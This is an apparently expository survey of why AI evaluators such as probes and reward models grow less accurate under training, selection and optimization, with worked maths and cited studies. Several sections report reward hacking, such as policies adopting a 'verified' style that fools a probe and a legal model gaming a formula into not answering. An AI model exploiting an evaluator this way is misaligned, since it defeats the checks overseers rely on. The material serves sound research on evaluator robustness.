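Early stopping can also hide large falls in accuracy. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) trained the upper layers of two image models to recognise brain tumours, with five random starts for each model. All ten runs ended five epochs after validation loss reached its minimum, so what would have happened later is unknown. For one of the models, the minimum came between epoch 7 and epoch 24 depending on the random start, although validation accuracy at that point was always between 96.9% and 97.8%. The medical heads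 and HSRM also used early stopping, so their published results cannot show whether accuracy would have collapsed with further training.

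## What if the labels or the metric are wrong in a consistent way?

When a head memorises random label errors, both its accuracy and its agreement with the labels fall on new cases, so a builder who watches a validation set can notice the problem. If the errors follow a pattern, the head can learn that pattern and apply it to new cases, so its agreement with their labels can keep rising while its accuracy falls.

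Suppose labellers judge 80% of answers correctly. The other 20% are long, wrong answers that the labellers mark "good". One head judges every answer correctly, and another has learned to copy the labellers.

| | Head that judges correctly | Head that copies the labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement, on training or unseen cases | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy if 60% of test cases are long wrong answers | 100% | 40% |

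If a head copies the labellers on a share $q$ of the long wrong answers, its label agreement is $0.8+0.2q$ and its accuracy is $1-0.2q$, so each point it gains on the metric lowers its accuracy by a point. On a test set where long wrong answers make up a share $s$, its accuracy is $1-sq$, so the loss depends on how common these answers are where people use the head. If the label errors were random, we would still expect the correct judge to score best on a validation set.

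The learning speeds from the earlier sections show when a head would pick up such a pattern. Suppose half of all answers are correct and 40% of each half are long. The label is $+1$ for "good" and $-1$ for "bad". The features contain a direction for correctness with variance 1, a direction for length with variance $\lambda$, and a constant. A linear head trains on squared error with unlimited data. In the best fit, a long wrong answer gets $-0.2$ from the constant and the correctness direction together, and $+0.6$ from the length direction. Its score at time $t$ is therefore

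$$s(t)=-0.2\,(1-e^{-t})+0.6\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}).$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, this score is negative until $t=100\ln 1.5$, or about 41, and until then the head is right about every answer. After that the score is positive, and accuracy drops from 100% to 80% as label agreement jumps from 80% to 100%. At the earlier rate of 2 units of time per epoch, this happens after about 20 epochs. Real answers vary in length, so the change would be more gradual.

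The head in this example already has unlimited data, so more labels from the same team would not prevent the drop. Early stopping helps only if the pattern lies in a weak enough direction. If $\lambda$ is a third or more, $s(t)$ is positive from the first step, so the head never does better than 80% and stopping early would not help.

### Ways a metric can be flawed

**Biased labels** are the simplest case. HSRM's uncorrected labels marked some right answers "incorrect" because of their notation, so a head trained on them could learn to treat that notation as a sign of error.

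**A stand-in quantity** is something the builder can record in place of what the head should judge. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained heads to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. In one of their nine text collections, the label comes from the level of the writer's course. A struggling student on an advanced course therefore gets an advanced label, and a head could do well by recognising the topics set on each course.

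**Leaked or duplicated data** can hide memorisation. Suppose 30% of the validation cases are copies of training cases, all with correct labels. At an early checkpoint, the head gets 80% of both the copies and the new cases right. Later, it has memorised the copies and gets them all right, but its accuracy on the new cases has dropped to 75%, so the validation score has risen from 80% to 82.5%.

The loss can treat **correct answers as negatives**, a problem that the mask for repeated answers addressed in the medical heads. If ten questions in a batch share an answer, all 100 pairings of those questions with the ten copies of the answer are correct, but without the mask the loss treats 90 of them as wrong.

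**A coding error in the metric** can make it rise without any improvement in the head's ranking. Suppose a program counts a pair as correctly ordered whenever the better solution's score is at least as high as the worse one's, so ties count as successes. If it first converts scores to probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, any probability above about 0.9998 rounds to 1. A head that wrongly scores the better solution 9 and the worse one 12 is then counted as correct, because both probabilities round to 1. As the head's weights grow during training, more pairs tie and the metric rises, although the ranking has not changed.

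### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied learning from consistently flawed labels. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They trained this weak teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger student on those labels. They also trained the same strong model on correct labels to get a ceiling for the student's performance.

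Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies measured against ground truth. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen features. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image network with an accuracy of 56.6%. A head on features from DINO, a stronger network trained without labels, reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was $(64.2-56.6)/(74.9-56.6)$, or about 42%. A head can therefore be clearly more accurate than the labels it learned from. But they trained the head for a fixed five epochs and do not report whether its accuracy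 peaked earlier.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports accuracy over time for reward models trained on the data used for ChatGPT, with labels from a weaker teacher model. These students recovered only about 10% of the accuracy gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. When the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher, its accuracy usually rose throughout training. When it was much stronger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

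Memorising individual labels cannot explain a fall in test accuracy within the first epoch, because the student has not yet seen any example twice. Accuracy more likely fell because the student was learning the teacher's typical mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

To measure the loss, Burns and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against ground truth. Its PGR was higher than at the end of training by about 5 percentage points for reward models and by 15 points for a set of language tasks. On the language tasks, its PGR was also 10 points higher than that of the checkpoint that agreed best with the teacher's labels on held-out data. If the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points of accuracy apart, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint on the test data may inflate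 these gains slightly.

Burns and colleagues trained all the layers of these students. They repeated some of the language tasks with linear heads on frozen features and found broadly similar results. They trained these heads for up to 200 epochs and used agreement with the teacher's labels to decide when to stop, so the results do not show how much accuracy the heads had lost by that point.

### Which errors does a head copy?

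Burns and colleagues also tested directly whether the pattern of the errors matters, using frozen features that a model in the GPT-4 family produced for school science questions. The teacher was a linear head that could use only some of the features. It trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student was a linear head with access to all the features, so it could copy the teacher exactly. It was hardly more accurate than the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right.

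They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to keep the share of wrong labels the same. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random flips to a teacher's labels, the student was about as accurate as that teacher, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

Some patterns of label error are especially easy to learn. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest texts, again at the same overall error rate, students learned these errors much faster than a weak model's mistakes. With random flips, the students' accuracy often improved throughout training. In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's label to the text itself, and PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

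Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of what a linear head inherits. Think of the teacher's error as a function of the input, and split it into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that some linear head on the student's features could reproduce and a remainder that none could. For a head trained to completion with squared error and unlimited data,

$$\text{student's squared error}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2,$$

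where $A$ is the error that would remain with correct labels and $\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$ is the average square of the reproducible part. The head filters out the remainder. Random errors also average out, because they are not a function of the input at all. More labels from the same teacher cannot remove $e_{\text{in}}$, however many the builder collects.

Two teachers with the same error rate can therefore produce very different students. Li and Cai also show that a builder without correct labels may be unable to tell which teacher is better. In one of their examples, two possible truths fit the same inputs and the same teachers' labels. One teacher's student has a squared error 1 higher than the teacher's under the first truth and 3 lower under the second.

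Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is possibly because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to fit. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be much easier for future models to predict, since those models learn from so much human writing. Text length is also probably easy to predict from a backbone's features, so a head may easily learn a bias towards long answers.

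### More data and cleaner labels

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) reproduces the rise and fall with artificial data. Each input contains class signals and random noise. In 30% of the inputs, all the signals are of a kind that the linear teacher cannot use, so it has to guess. The teacher was right on 85.1% of all inputs. The student was a small network with a trainable first layer, which can learn both kinds of signal.

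With 75 examples, the student fitted every label but was about as accurate as its teacher. With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than its teacher. With 20,000, it came close to perfect accuracy early on, the highest peak of the three. It then lost this gain as its agreement with the training labels kept rising, and it ended up less accurate than the student trained on 2,000.

Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs, but they explain the decline only informally. In their account, the gradient shifts towards mislabelled examples, as it does with random errors, and this can undo what the student has learned about the harder signals. The teacher's guesses also come from a fixed linear rule applied to the noise in each input, rather than being truly random, so a student with enough examples can learn to reproduce them.

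Removing doubtful labels can help, but it can also introduce a new bias. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter student on mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. On GSM8K, this raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3% and its PGR from 7% to 99%. PGR rose much more than accuracy because the teacher and the ceiling were less than 6 points apart, so each point of accuracy added about 18 points of PGR.

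Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate but eventually made the student worse. On a harder set of problems, filtering lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and more than halved the share of counting and probability questions. This left the student with few examples of the problems its teacher found hard.

### A theory for heads on frozen features

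Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out how a student network's error changes as it trains on a teacher network's predictions. Each network has one hidden layer of fixed random weights, so training either one means training a linear head on frozen features. The teacher has $m$ features and fits the truth as well as those allow. The student has unlimited features and training data, and starts with its output weights at zero.

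Let $\psi_i$ be the variance of the student's features along direction $i$, and let $g_i$ be the teacher's prediction along that direction. After time $t$, the student's prediction for an input $x$ is

$$f_t(x)=\sum_i\bigl(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\bigr)\,g_i\,e_i(x),$$

where $e_i(x)$ is the input's standardised position along direction $i$. This is the same learning rule as for noisy ratings, with the teacher's predictions in place of the best-fitting weights. Eventually, the student reproduces the teacher completely.

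The teacher's error depends on a number $\nu$, the variance at which its capacity runs out. It is the solution of

$$\sum_i\frac{\psi_i}{\psi_i+\nu}=m.$$

The teacher captures directions with variances well above $\nu$ and mostly misses those well below it. If $b_i$ is the true component along direction $i$, scaled so that the squares add up to 1, the teacher's squared error is

$$E_{\text{teacher}}=\sum_i\frac{\nu}{\psi_i+\nu}\,b_i^2 .$$

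The student's squared error is the sum of a bias $B(t)$ and a variance $V(t)$:

$$B(t)=\sum_i\left(\frac{\nu+\psi_i e^{-\psi_i t}}{\psi_i+\nu}\right)^{2}b_i^2,\qquad V(t)=v\sum_i a_i\bigl(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $v=\sum_i \nu\psi_i b_i^2/(\psi_i+\nu)^2$, and the $a_i$ are proportional to $\psi_i/(\psi_i+\nu)^2$ and sum to 1. The bias $B$ is the error that remains after averaging over teachers built from different random features, and it falls as the student learns the truth. The variance $V$ rises as the student also learns the errors specific to one teacher's random features. At the start of training, $B$ is 1 and $V$ is 0. If training continues indefinitely, $B+V$ converges to $E_{\text{teacher}}$.

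For a worked example, suppose the whole truth lies along one direction with variance 1, and there are 10,000 other directions with variance 0.001 each. A teacher with 90 features then has $\nu\approx0.11$. Its predictions contain 0.9 of the truth plus spurious variation, with variance 0.09, spread over the weak directions. Its squared error is $0.1^2+0.09=0.10$. To a close approximation, the student's error is

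$$(0.1+0.9e^{-t})^2+0.09\,(1-e^{-0.001t})^2 .$$

| Time $t$ | Squared difference from the teacher's labels | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| 5,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.099 |

Because the data are unlimited, the values in the middle column are the same for training cases and new ones. They improve at every step, while the true error falls to a tenth of the teacher's error and then rises again.

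The best student in this example has an error close to $0.10^2$, the square of the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can do better than the square. Without the variance and the exponential terms, the student's error would be $\sum_i\bigl(\nu/(\psi_i+\nu)\bigr)^2b_i^2$, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. For a standard type of hidden unit, they also show that the student can reach an error of this order if the truth has a single level of complexity. A suitable stopping time is

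$$T=\frac{\ln m+\ln(1/E_{\text{teacher}})}{\psi},$$

where $\psi$ is the variance along the direction of the truth. In the example this gives $T=\ln 90+\ln 10$, or about 6.8.

A truth with several parts is harder to learn, because the student may need to train so long to learn a weak part that it also learns the teacher's errors. No stopping time then reaches the squared error. If the teacher cannot represent some part of the truth, the student may gain very little, because that part is missing from the teacher's labels.

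The formulas assume that the random features behave like normally distributed ones, and simulations agree with the formulas closely. The formulas describe squared error rather than how often the verdict is right. If the truth in the example is $+1$ or $-1$ and the spurious part is normally distributed, the fully trained student still gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time. The long wrong answers at the start of this section reduce accuracy far more, because the teacher's errors are concentrated in one kind of case and are large enough to reverse the verdict.

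### Correct labels, but a cue that fails elsewhere

A head can also fail on new data when all its labels are right. Suppose every correct answer in the training data is long and every wrong one is short. A head that classifies answers only by length will be right on all unseen cases from the same source, but right only half the time on data where length is unrelated to correctness.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured separately how several changes in the data affect a head. They trained linear heads on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. Average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions from the same exam. It fell by 0.03 on medical specialties missing from the training data, and by about 0.10 when the same questions were rewritten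 in other styles, such as a doctor's notes or casual speech.

The drops were larger on other exams, at 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another, where the heads were barely better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 questions from the harder exam in the style of the original one, and AUROC stayed at 0.56. They suspect the heads had learned something about how the original exam's writers wrote wrong options, but they reached this explanation by elimination. They also picked each head's layer by its score on the original test questions, which probably makes the drops look slightly too large.

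How well a head transfers also depends on its backbone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness heads on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. Llama heads beat always giving the most common verdict by 18.9 points on their own dataset and by 15.2 points on the others. Gemma and Qwen heads did worse than that baseline on the other datasets.

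One explanation is that a backbone has no single direction for truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions separating true from false on different tasks are nearly at right angles, so a head trained on one task measures something almost unrelated to truth on another. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) improves on ordinary linear heads by adding trainable vectors to the backbone's input, but it too transfers poorly between very different datasets.

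In the study of language learners, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained heads on eight collections of texts and tested them on the ninth. Agreement with the labelled levels, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.59 on new texts from collections seen in training and 0.38 on the collection left out. The heads' lead over a simple model that used only text, sentence and word length shrank from 0.14 to 0.04. Some of this loss may come from the labels, because the collections assign levels differently.

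Heads do not always depend on superficial cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained heads to predict what capabilities a model needs to answer a request. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the heads predicted the tested property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used only the text.

These studies compare finished heads, so they do not show whether accuracy on other datasets fell during training or was low from the start. In either case, validation curves may not reveal the problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained heads for 1,000 epochs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and saw little or no overfitting on their validation sets. But a linear head that averages its score over a prompt's tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

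The long prompts could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code around a short harmful request, so the request barely changed the average. A head that learns which tokens to weight most missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on shorter prompts, but only 1.3% when its training included long prompts.

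## How can selection and further training reward the worse evaluator?

A builder uses the validation score to decide how long to train a head, how large to make it and how strongly to penalise large weights. If the validation labels contain systematic errors, each of these decisions can favour the worse head.

### Choosing settings with a flawed score

In the earlier example, where labellers mark long wrong answers "good", a linear head starts to reproduce the labellers' error after about 20 epochs if correctness has a variance of 1 and length has a variance of 0.01.

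A penalty on large weights can delay or prevent this too. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, a fully trained head reaches only the share $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ of the best-fitting weight in a direction with variance $\lambda$. The score of a long wrong answer is then

$$-\frac{0.2}{1+\beta}+0.6\,\frac{0.01}{0.01+\beta},$$

which is negative, and therefore right, as long as $\beta$ is above about 0.021. The size of the head matters in the same way, because a head that can use only the strongest directions cannot use length at all.

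| Decision | 100% accuracy, 80% label agreement | 80% accuracy, 100% label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Up to about 20 epochs | Longer |
| Weight penalty | Above 0.021 | Below 0.021 |
| Features available to the head | Strongest directions only | All directions |

A builder who chooses by label agreement will always pick the right-hand column, and will conclude that longer training, weaker regularisation and a larger head all help. More validation cases from the same labellers would only make the builder more confident. Real cases are usually milder. In the medical study, test accuracy still improved, though less than validation accuracy.

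### Why the best score is usually too high

Picking the highest score also causes a bias when the labels are perfect. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the builder scores each on 400 cases. The standard error of one score, its typical deviation by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{400}}=0.0229,$$

or 2.3 percentage points. If the deviations are independent and roughly normal, the probability that all 100 lie below $z$ standard errors is $\Phi(z)^{100}$. This passes 50% at $z=2.46$, so the largest deviation is usually around that size. Its average is

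$$m_{100}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\;d\bigl[\Phi(z)^{100}\bigr]\approx2.51 .$$

The best checkpoint is therefore expected to look $2.51\times2.29\approx5.7$ points too good, with a score of 75.7%.

Neighbouring checkpoints of one head give less, because they agree on nearly every case. If the validation set happens to be easy, all their scores rise together and none gains an advantage. Only the cases on which one checkpoint is right and another wrong can separate them. Let $d$ be the share of such cases for any two checkpoints of equal accuracy. The difference between their scores has variance $d/n$ on $n$ cases, and each checkpoint contributes half of it. The expected excess of the best of $k$ checkpoints is then

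$$m_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} .$$

Two unrelated heads with 70% accuracy differ in this way on 42% of cases, which gives back the 5.7 points. With 400 cases, the excess in percentage points is:

| Checkpoints compared | Unrelated ($d=42\%$) | $d=10\%$ | $d=2\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

In a real run, distant checkpoints differ more than neighbouring ones, so the excess depends on how much the head changes over the whole run. Separate runs with different settings or random starts are closer to the case in the first column.

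If all the candidates are equally good, the only harm in picking the top scorer is that its score overstates its accuracy. But chance can also make a worse head outscore a better one. Suppose one head has a true accuracy of 75% and competes with 99 unrelated heads at 70%. On 400 cases, the better head gets the top score only about 38% of the time. On 4,000 cases, it would almost always win. This is the main difference from a flawed metric, which more cases would not fix.

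Small validation sets make this problem much worse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. With 36 samples, the standard error of a score near 50% is over 8 percentage points.

The bias can be modest when there are few settings to choose from. *GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors for language models out of small logic circuits and compares them with ordinary probes on 24 tasks. An earlier version of the analysis used test accuracy to choose a setting for each method. Choosing on validation data instead lowered average test accuracy by 0 to 1.4 points, depending on the method.

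### When AI agents choose the model to submit

AI research agents are language models that write training code, run it, compare the resulting models and submit one of them. They may try many candidates with nobody checking the comparison, which makes them a good test of how much selection errors hurt results in practice.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran agents for 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning competitions. They compared the submission that had the best agent-reported validation score to the one that scored best on the hidden test data. The figures are average percentiles, where a percentile is the share of human entries that a submission beat.

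| How the agent searched | Best by validation | Best by test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always improving the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always improving the best attempt | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balancing good attempts with less explored ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The independent attempts produced a submission about as good as the best from the continuous session, but it often wasn't the one with the highest validation score. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the scores were not comparable because each attempt set aside its own validation data, but they did not test this. The errors in the scores are also less correlated across independent attempts, so the top score overstates its submission's quality by more. Some gap in test score between the selected submission and the best one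 is unavoidable, because the best test score is partly due to luck.

Running more agents did not solve the problem. On 14 of the competitions, running three agents in parallel raised the best available percentile from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen submission's percentile rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, an increase well within the uncertainty.

Inconsistent validation can also stop progress. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), agents that designed their own validation and reported their own scores reached an average percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed validation data whose labels the agents could not see, the same system rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Its final result was still almost 4 points below that of the submission with the best test score.

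Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noisy evaluation caused the earlier stagnation and that the agents did not memorise the validation data, because test performance kept rising even when they chose the final submission with the same data that had guided the search. They also found a fault other than noise in self-reported scores. In one case, a bug in an agent's evaluation code produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, and no correctly scored candidate could beat those.

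Repeated use of a validation set does little harm if the set is large and the agent sees only scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents eight tasks, including training a reward model on human preferences. They then described each agent's best strategy in 32 tokens and gave the description to a fresh agent without access to the validation scores. The fresh agents largely matched the original results, so the gains can't have depended much on peculiarities of the validation cases.

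Bertran and colleagues also derived a limit on the possible bias. Suppose an agent submits up to 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. The first seven improvements could be spread over the 50 submissions in about 14 million ways, but the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 validation cases, the validation accuracy of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, at an overall confidence level of 95%.

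That protection disappears if the agent can use the validation data directly. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents this access and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

It also disappears when the validation set contains few independent cases. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had a coding agent look for a way to predict a model's result on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could test each method on results from six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

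Selection sometimes makes no visible difference. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents train other agents, Claude Opus 5.5 used 56 held-out tasks to pick step 98 of 111, and GPT-6.1 Sol used 26 tasks to pick update 60 of 81. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last step, and its result was within noise of the others.

### When a model supplies its own labels

So far, the labels have stayed the same while the head or the builder's choice changed. In self-training, the labels change too, because the model being trained produces them.

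In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics without an answer key. A majority vote took the place of an evaluator head. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the label. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely.

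This helps when the model's most common answer is correct. If the model gets a problem right 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be right, so reward and accuracy rise together. If it is right 30% of the time but gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong. Training can then raise the reward from 40% to 100% while accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

An even easier way to earn the reward across many problems is to give the same answer to all of them. All 32 solutions then agree, whatever the problem.

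Shafayat and colleagues saw the model end up close to this. When it was trained on 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on three held-out tests at first rose about as fast as with correct labels. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around twice the original model's, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model's output probabilities suddenly moved much further from the original model's. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem.

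The collapse seems to come from updating the labels during training, not just from errors in them. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority votes from the original model before training and kept them fixed, training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model can no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer to every question. Fixed labels can still teach the original model's consistent mistakes, but they limit how far those mistakes can spread.

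The collapse seems to come sooner on harder problems. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, it came only after more than two epochs. Training on the easiest third of the competition problems delayed it past three epochs. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of one test, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. The model soon gave the same answer on nearly every attempt at a problem, so all its solutions earned the same reward and training had nothing left to reinforce.

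### Training a model against a fixed evaluator

An evaluator can also become less accurate in use without changing. When its score serves as the reward for training another model, called the policy, that training changes what the policy writes. The policy may move towards outputs that the evaluator scores too highly, even if such outputs were rare when the builder tested the evaluator. Stopping the evaluator's training at the right epoch does not prevent this.

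Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this with a linear head in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project. Their policy was a small language model, with half a billion parameters, that solved Countdown puzzles, which require combining three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly.

The policy was first trained with the checker's verdicts as the reward. A head was then trained to predict whether the policy's next answer would be correct, using the policy's hidden states just after it finished reasoning. The head's AUROC on new puzzles was about 0.98. Using the head to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

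Next, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the head's score as the only reward. One run started from the policy that had produced the head's training data, and another from an earlier version trained only on example solutions. The checker scored the outputs only to track results, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable but wrong one.

| Step | Head's score, later policy | Checker's score, later policy | Head's score, earlier policy | Checker's score, earlier policy |
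|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

On separate puzzles, the share of correct first answers fell from 55.0% to 23.6% for the later policy and from 29.0% to 7.3% for the earlier one. Using the head's score as the reward did no harm to the later policy for about 30 steps. The earlier policy's outputs differed from the head's training data from the start, and its score from the checker had already dropped by step 20.

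The policies had learned to write in a style that the head associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style, such as numbered steps or the word "verified". In the head's original setting, 15% of solutions had at least three markers, and the correlation between the number of markers and correctness was 0.32. After the run from the earlier policy, every solution had at least three, and the correlation fell to 0.03.

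However, the head's features were not fully fixed in these runs. The head's weights stayed the same, but Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly replaced the backbone that supplied the hidden states with the latest version of the policy. Some of the head's errors may therefore come from changes in the hidden states rather than from the new writing style. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran this experiment only with the smallest model.

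### How a nearly perfect evaluator can fail

An AUROC of 0.98 describes how well the head ranks solutions that the original policy tends to write. It gives very little weight to rare ones. Suppose a policy's outputs are of three kinds:

- 55% are correct, and the evaluator scores them 0.9.
- 44.9% are wrong, and the evaluator scores them 0.1.
- 0.1% are wrong but written in a style that earns a score of 0.99.

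The evaluator's AUROC is 0.998. Now train the policy to maximise its average score, minus a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from its original output probabilities $p_0$. (The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The best possible policy under this rule gives an output $y$ with score $s(y)$ a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\tau}.$$

A smaller penalty lets the policy move further:

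| Penalty $\tau$ | Average score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 6% |

The evaluator is the same in every row. It is very useful under light optimization pressure because the policy mainly learns to avoid ordinary mistakes. Once those mistakes are gone, the policy can raise its score further only by writing more of the rare outputs that the evaluator overrates.

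This also shows why picking the best of a few solutions is much safer. Picking the best of 16 makes any kind of output at most 16 times as common, so the overrated kind would make up no more than 1.6% of the picks, and accuracy would be about 98%. With thousands of solutions, at least one of the overrated kind would almost certainly appear and be picked.

Keeping the reward for wrong answers low removes the incentive. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the head's score by the checker's, a wrong answer could receive a reward of at most 0.1, and the collapse did not occur. This method requires a reliable checker, which most builders of evaluators lack.

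### A legal model that stopped answering

Training can also exploit a gap in the reward that its designer never thought about. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward formula counted citations, legal terms and words, but did not depend on whether the answer was right. The first three rows below come from 84 held-out questions and the last from a larger set of 320.

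| Step | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |
| 476 (end) | About 1.7 | 7.2% |

The final accuracy was only 7.2% because the model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a readable "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Poor legal reasoning alone wouldn't explain such a low score, since guessing would be right about half the time. The prompt's instructions put the answer at the end, but the reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so many probably ended before reaching it.

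When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. It gave only about 35 answers, too few to tell whether its legal reasoning had changed. Sahoo and Shenk did a single run with a hand-written formula, so this is not direct evidence about trained heads. It does show that the damage can start quickly, since accuracy had dropped by a third within the first tenth of training.

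### Does a more accurate reward model make a better reward?

These cases suggest that an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test set only weakly predicts how well it will work as a reward. Earlier studies of reward models found signs of this.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data with different random starts. They used each one to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, and treated a much larger reward model's scores as the true quality. With some of the small models, the true quality of the chosen responses eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Validation loss did not predict which models would have this problem, and the one with the highest loss did not have it.

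Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but another result from Coste and colleagues fits the explanation that each reward model overrates different rare responses. When they scored each response by the lowest of the five models' scores, quality no longer declined. Using the lowest score would work less well if all five models had learned the same error from their labels.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, 2024) trained language models to write relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models saved at different points in their training. The best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones.

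The evidence for a real paradox is fairly weak, though. Chen and colleagues judged the language models with three other reward models, which were themselves between 70% and 78% accurate. They also looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training length, so part of its lead may be due to chance, as with the best of 100 checkpoints.

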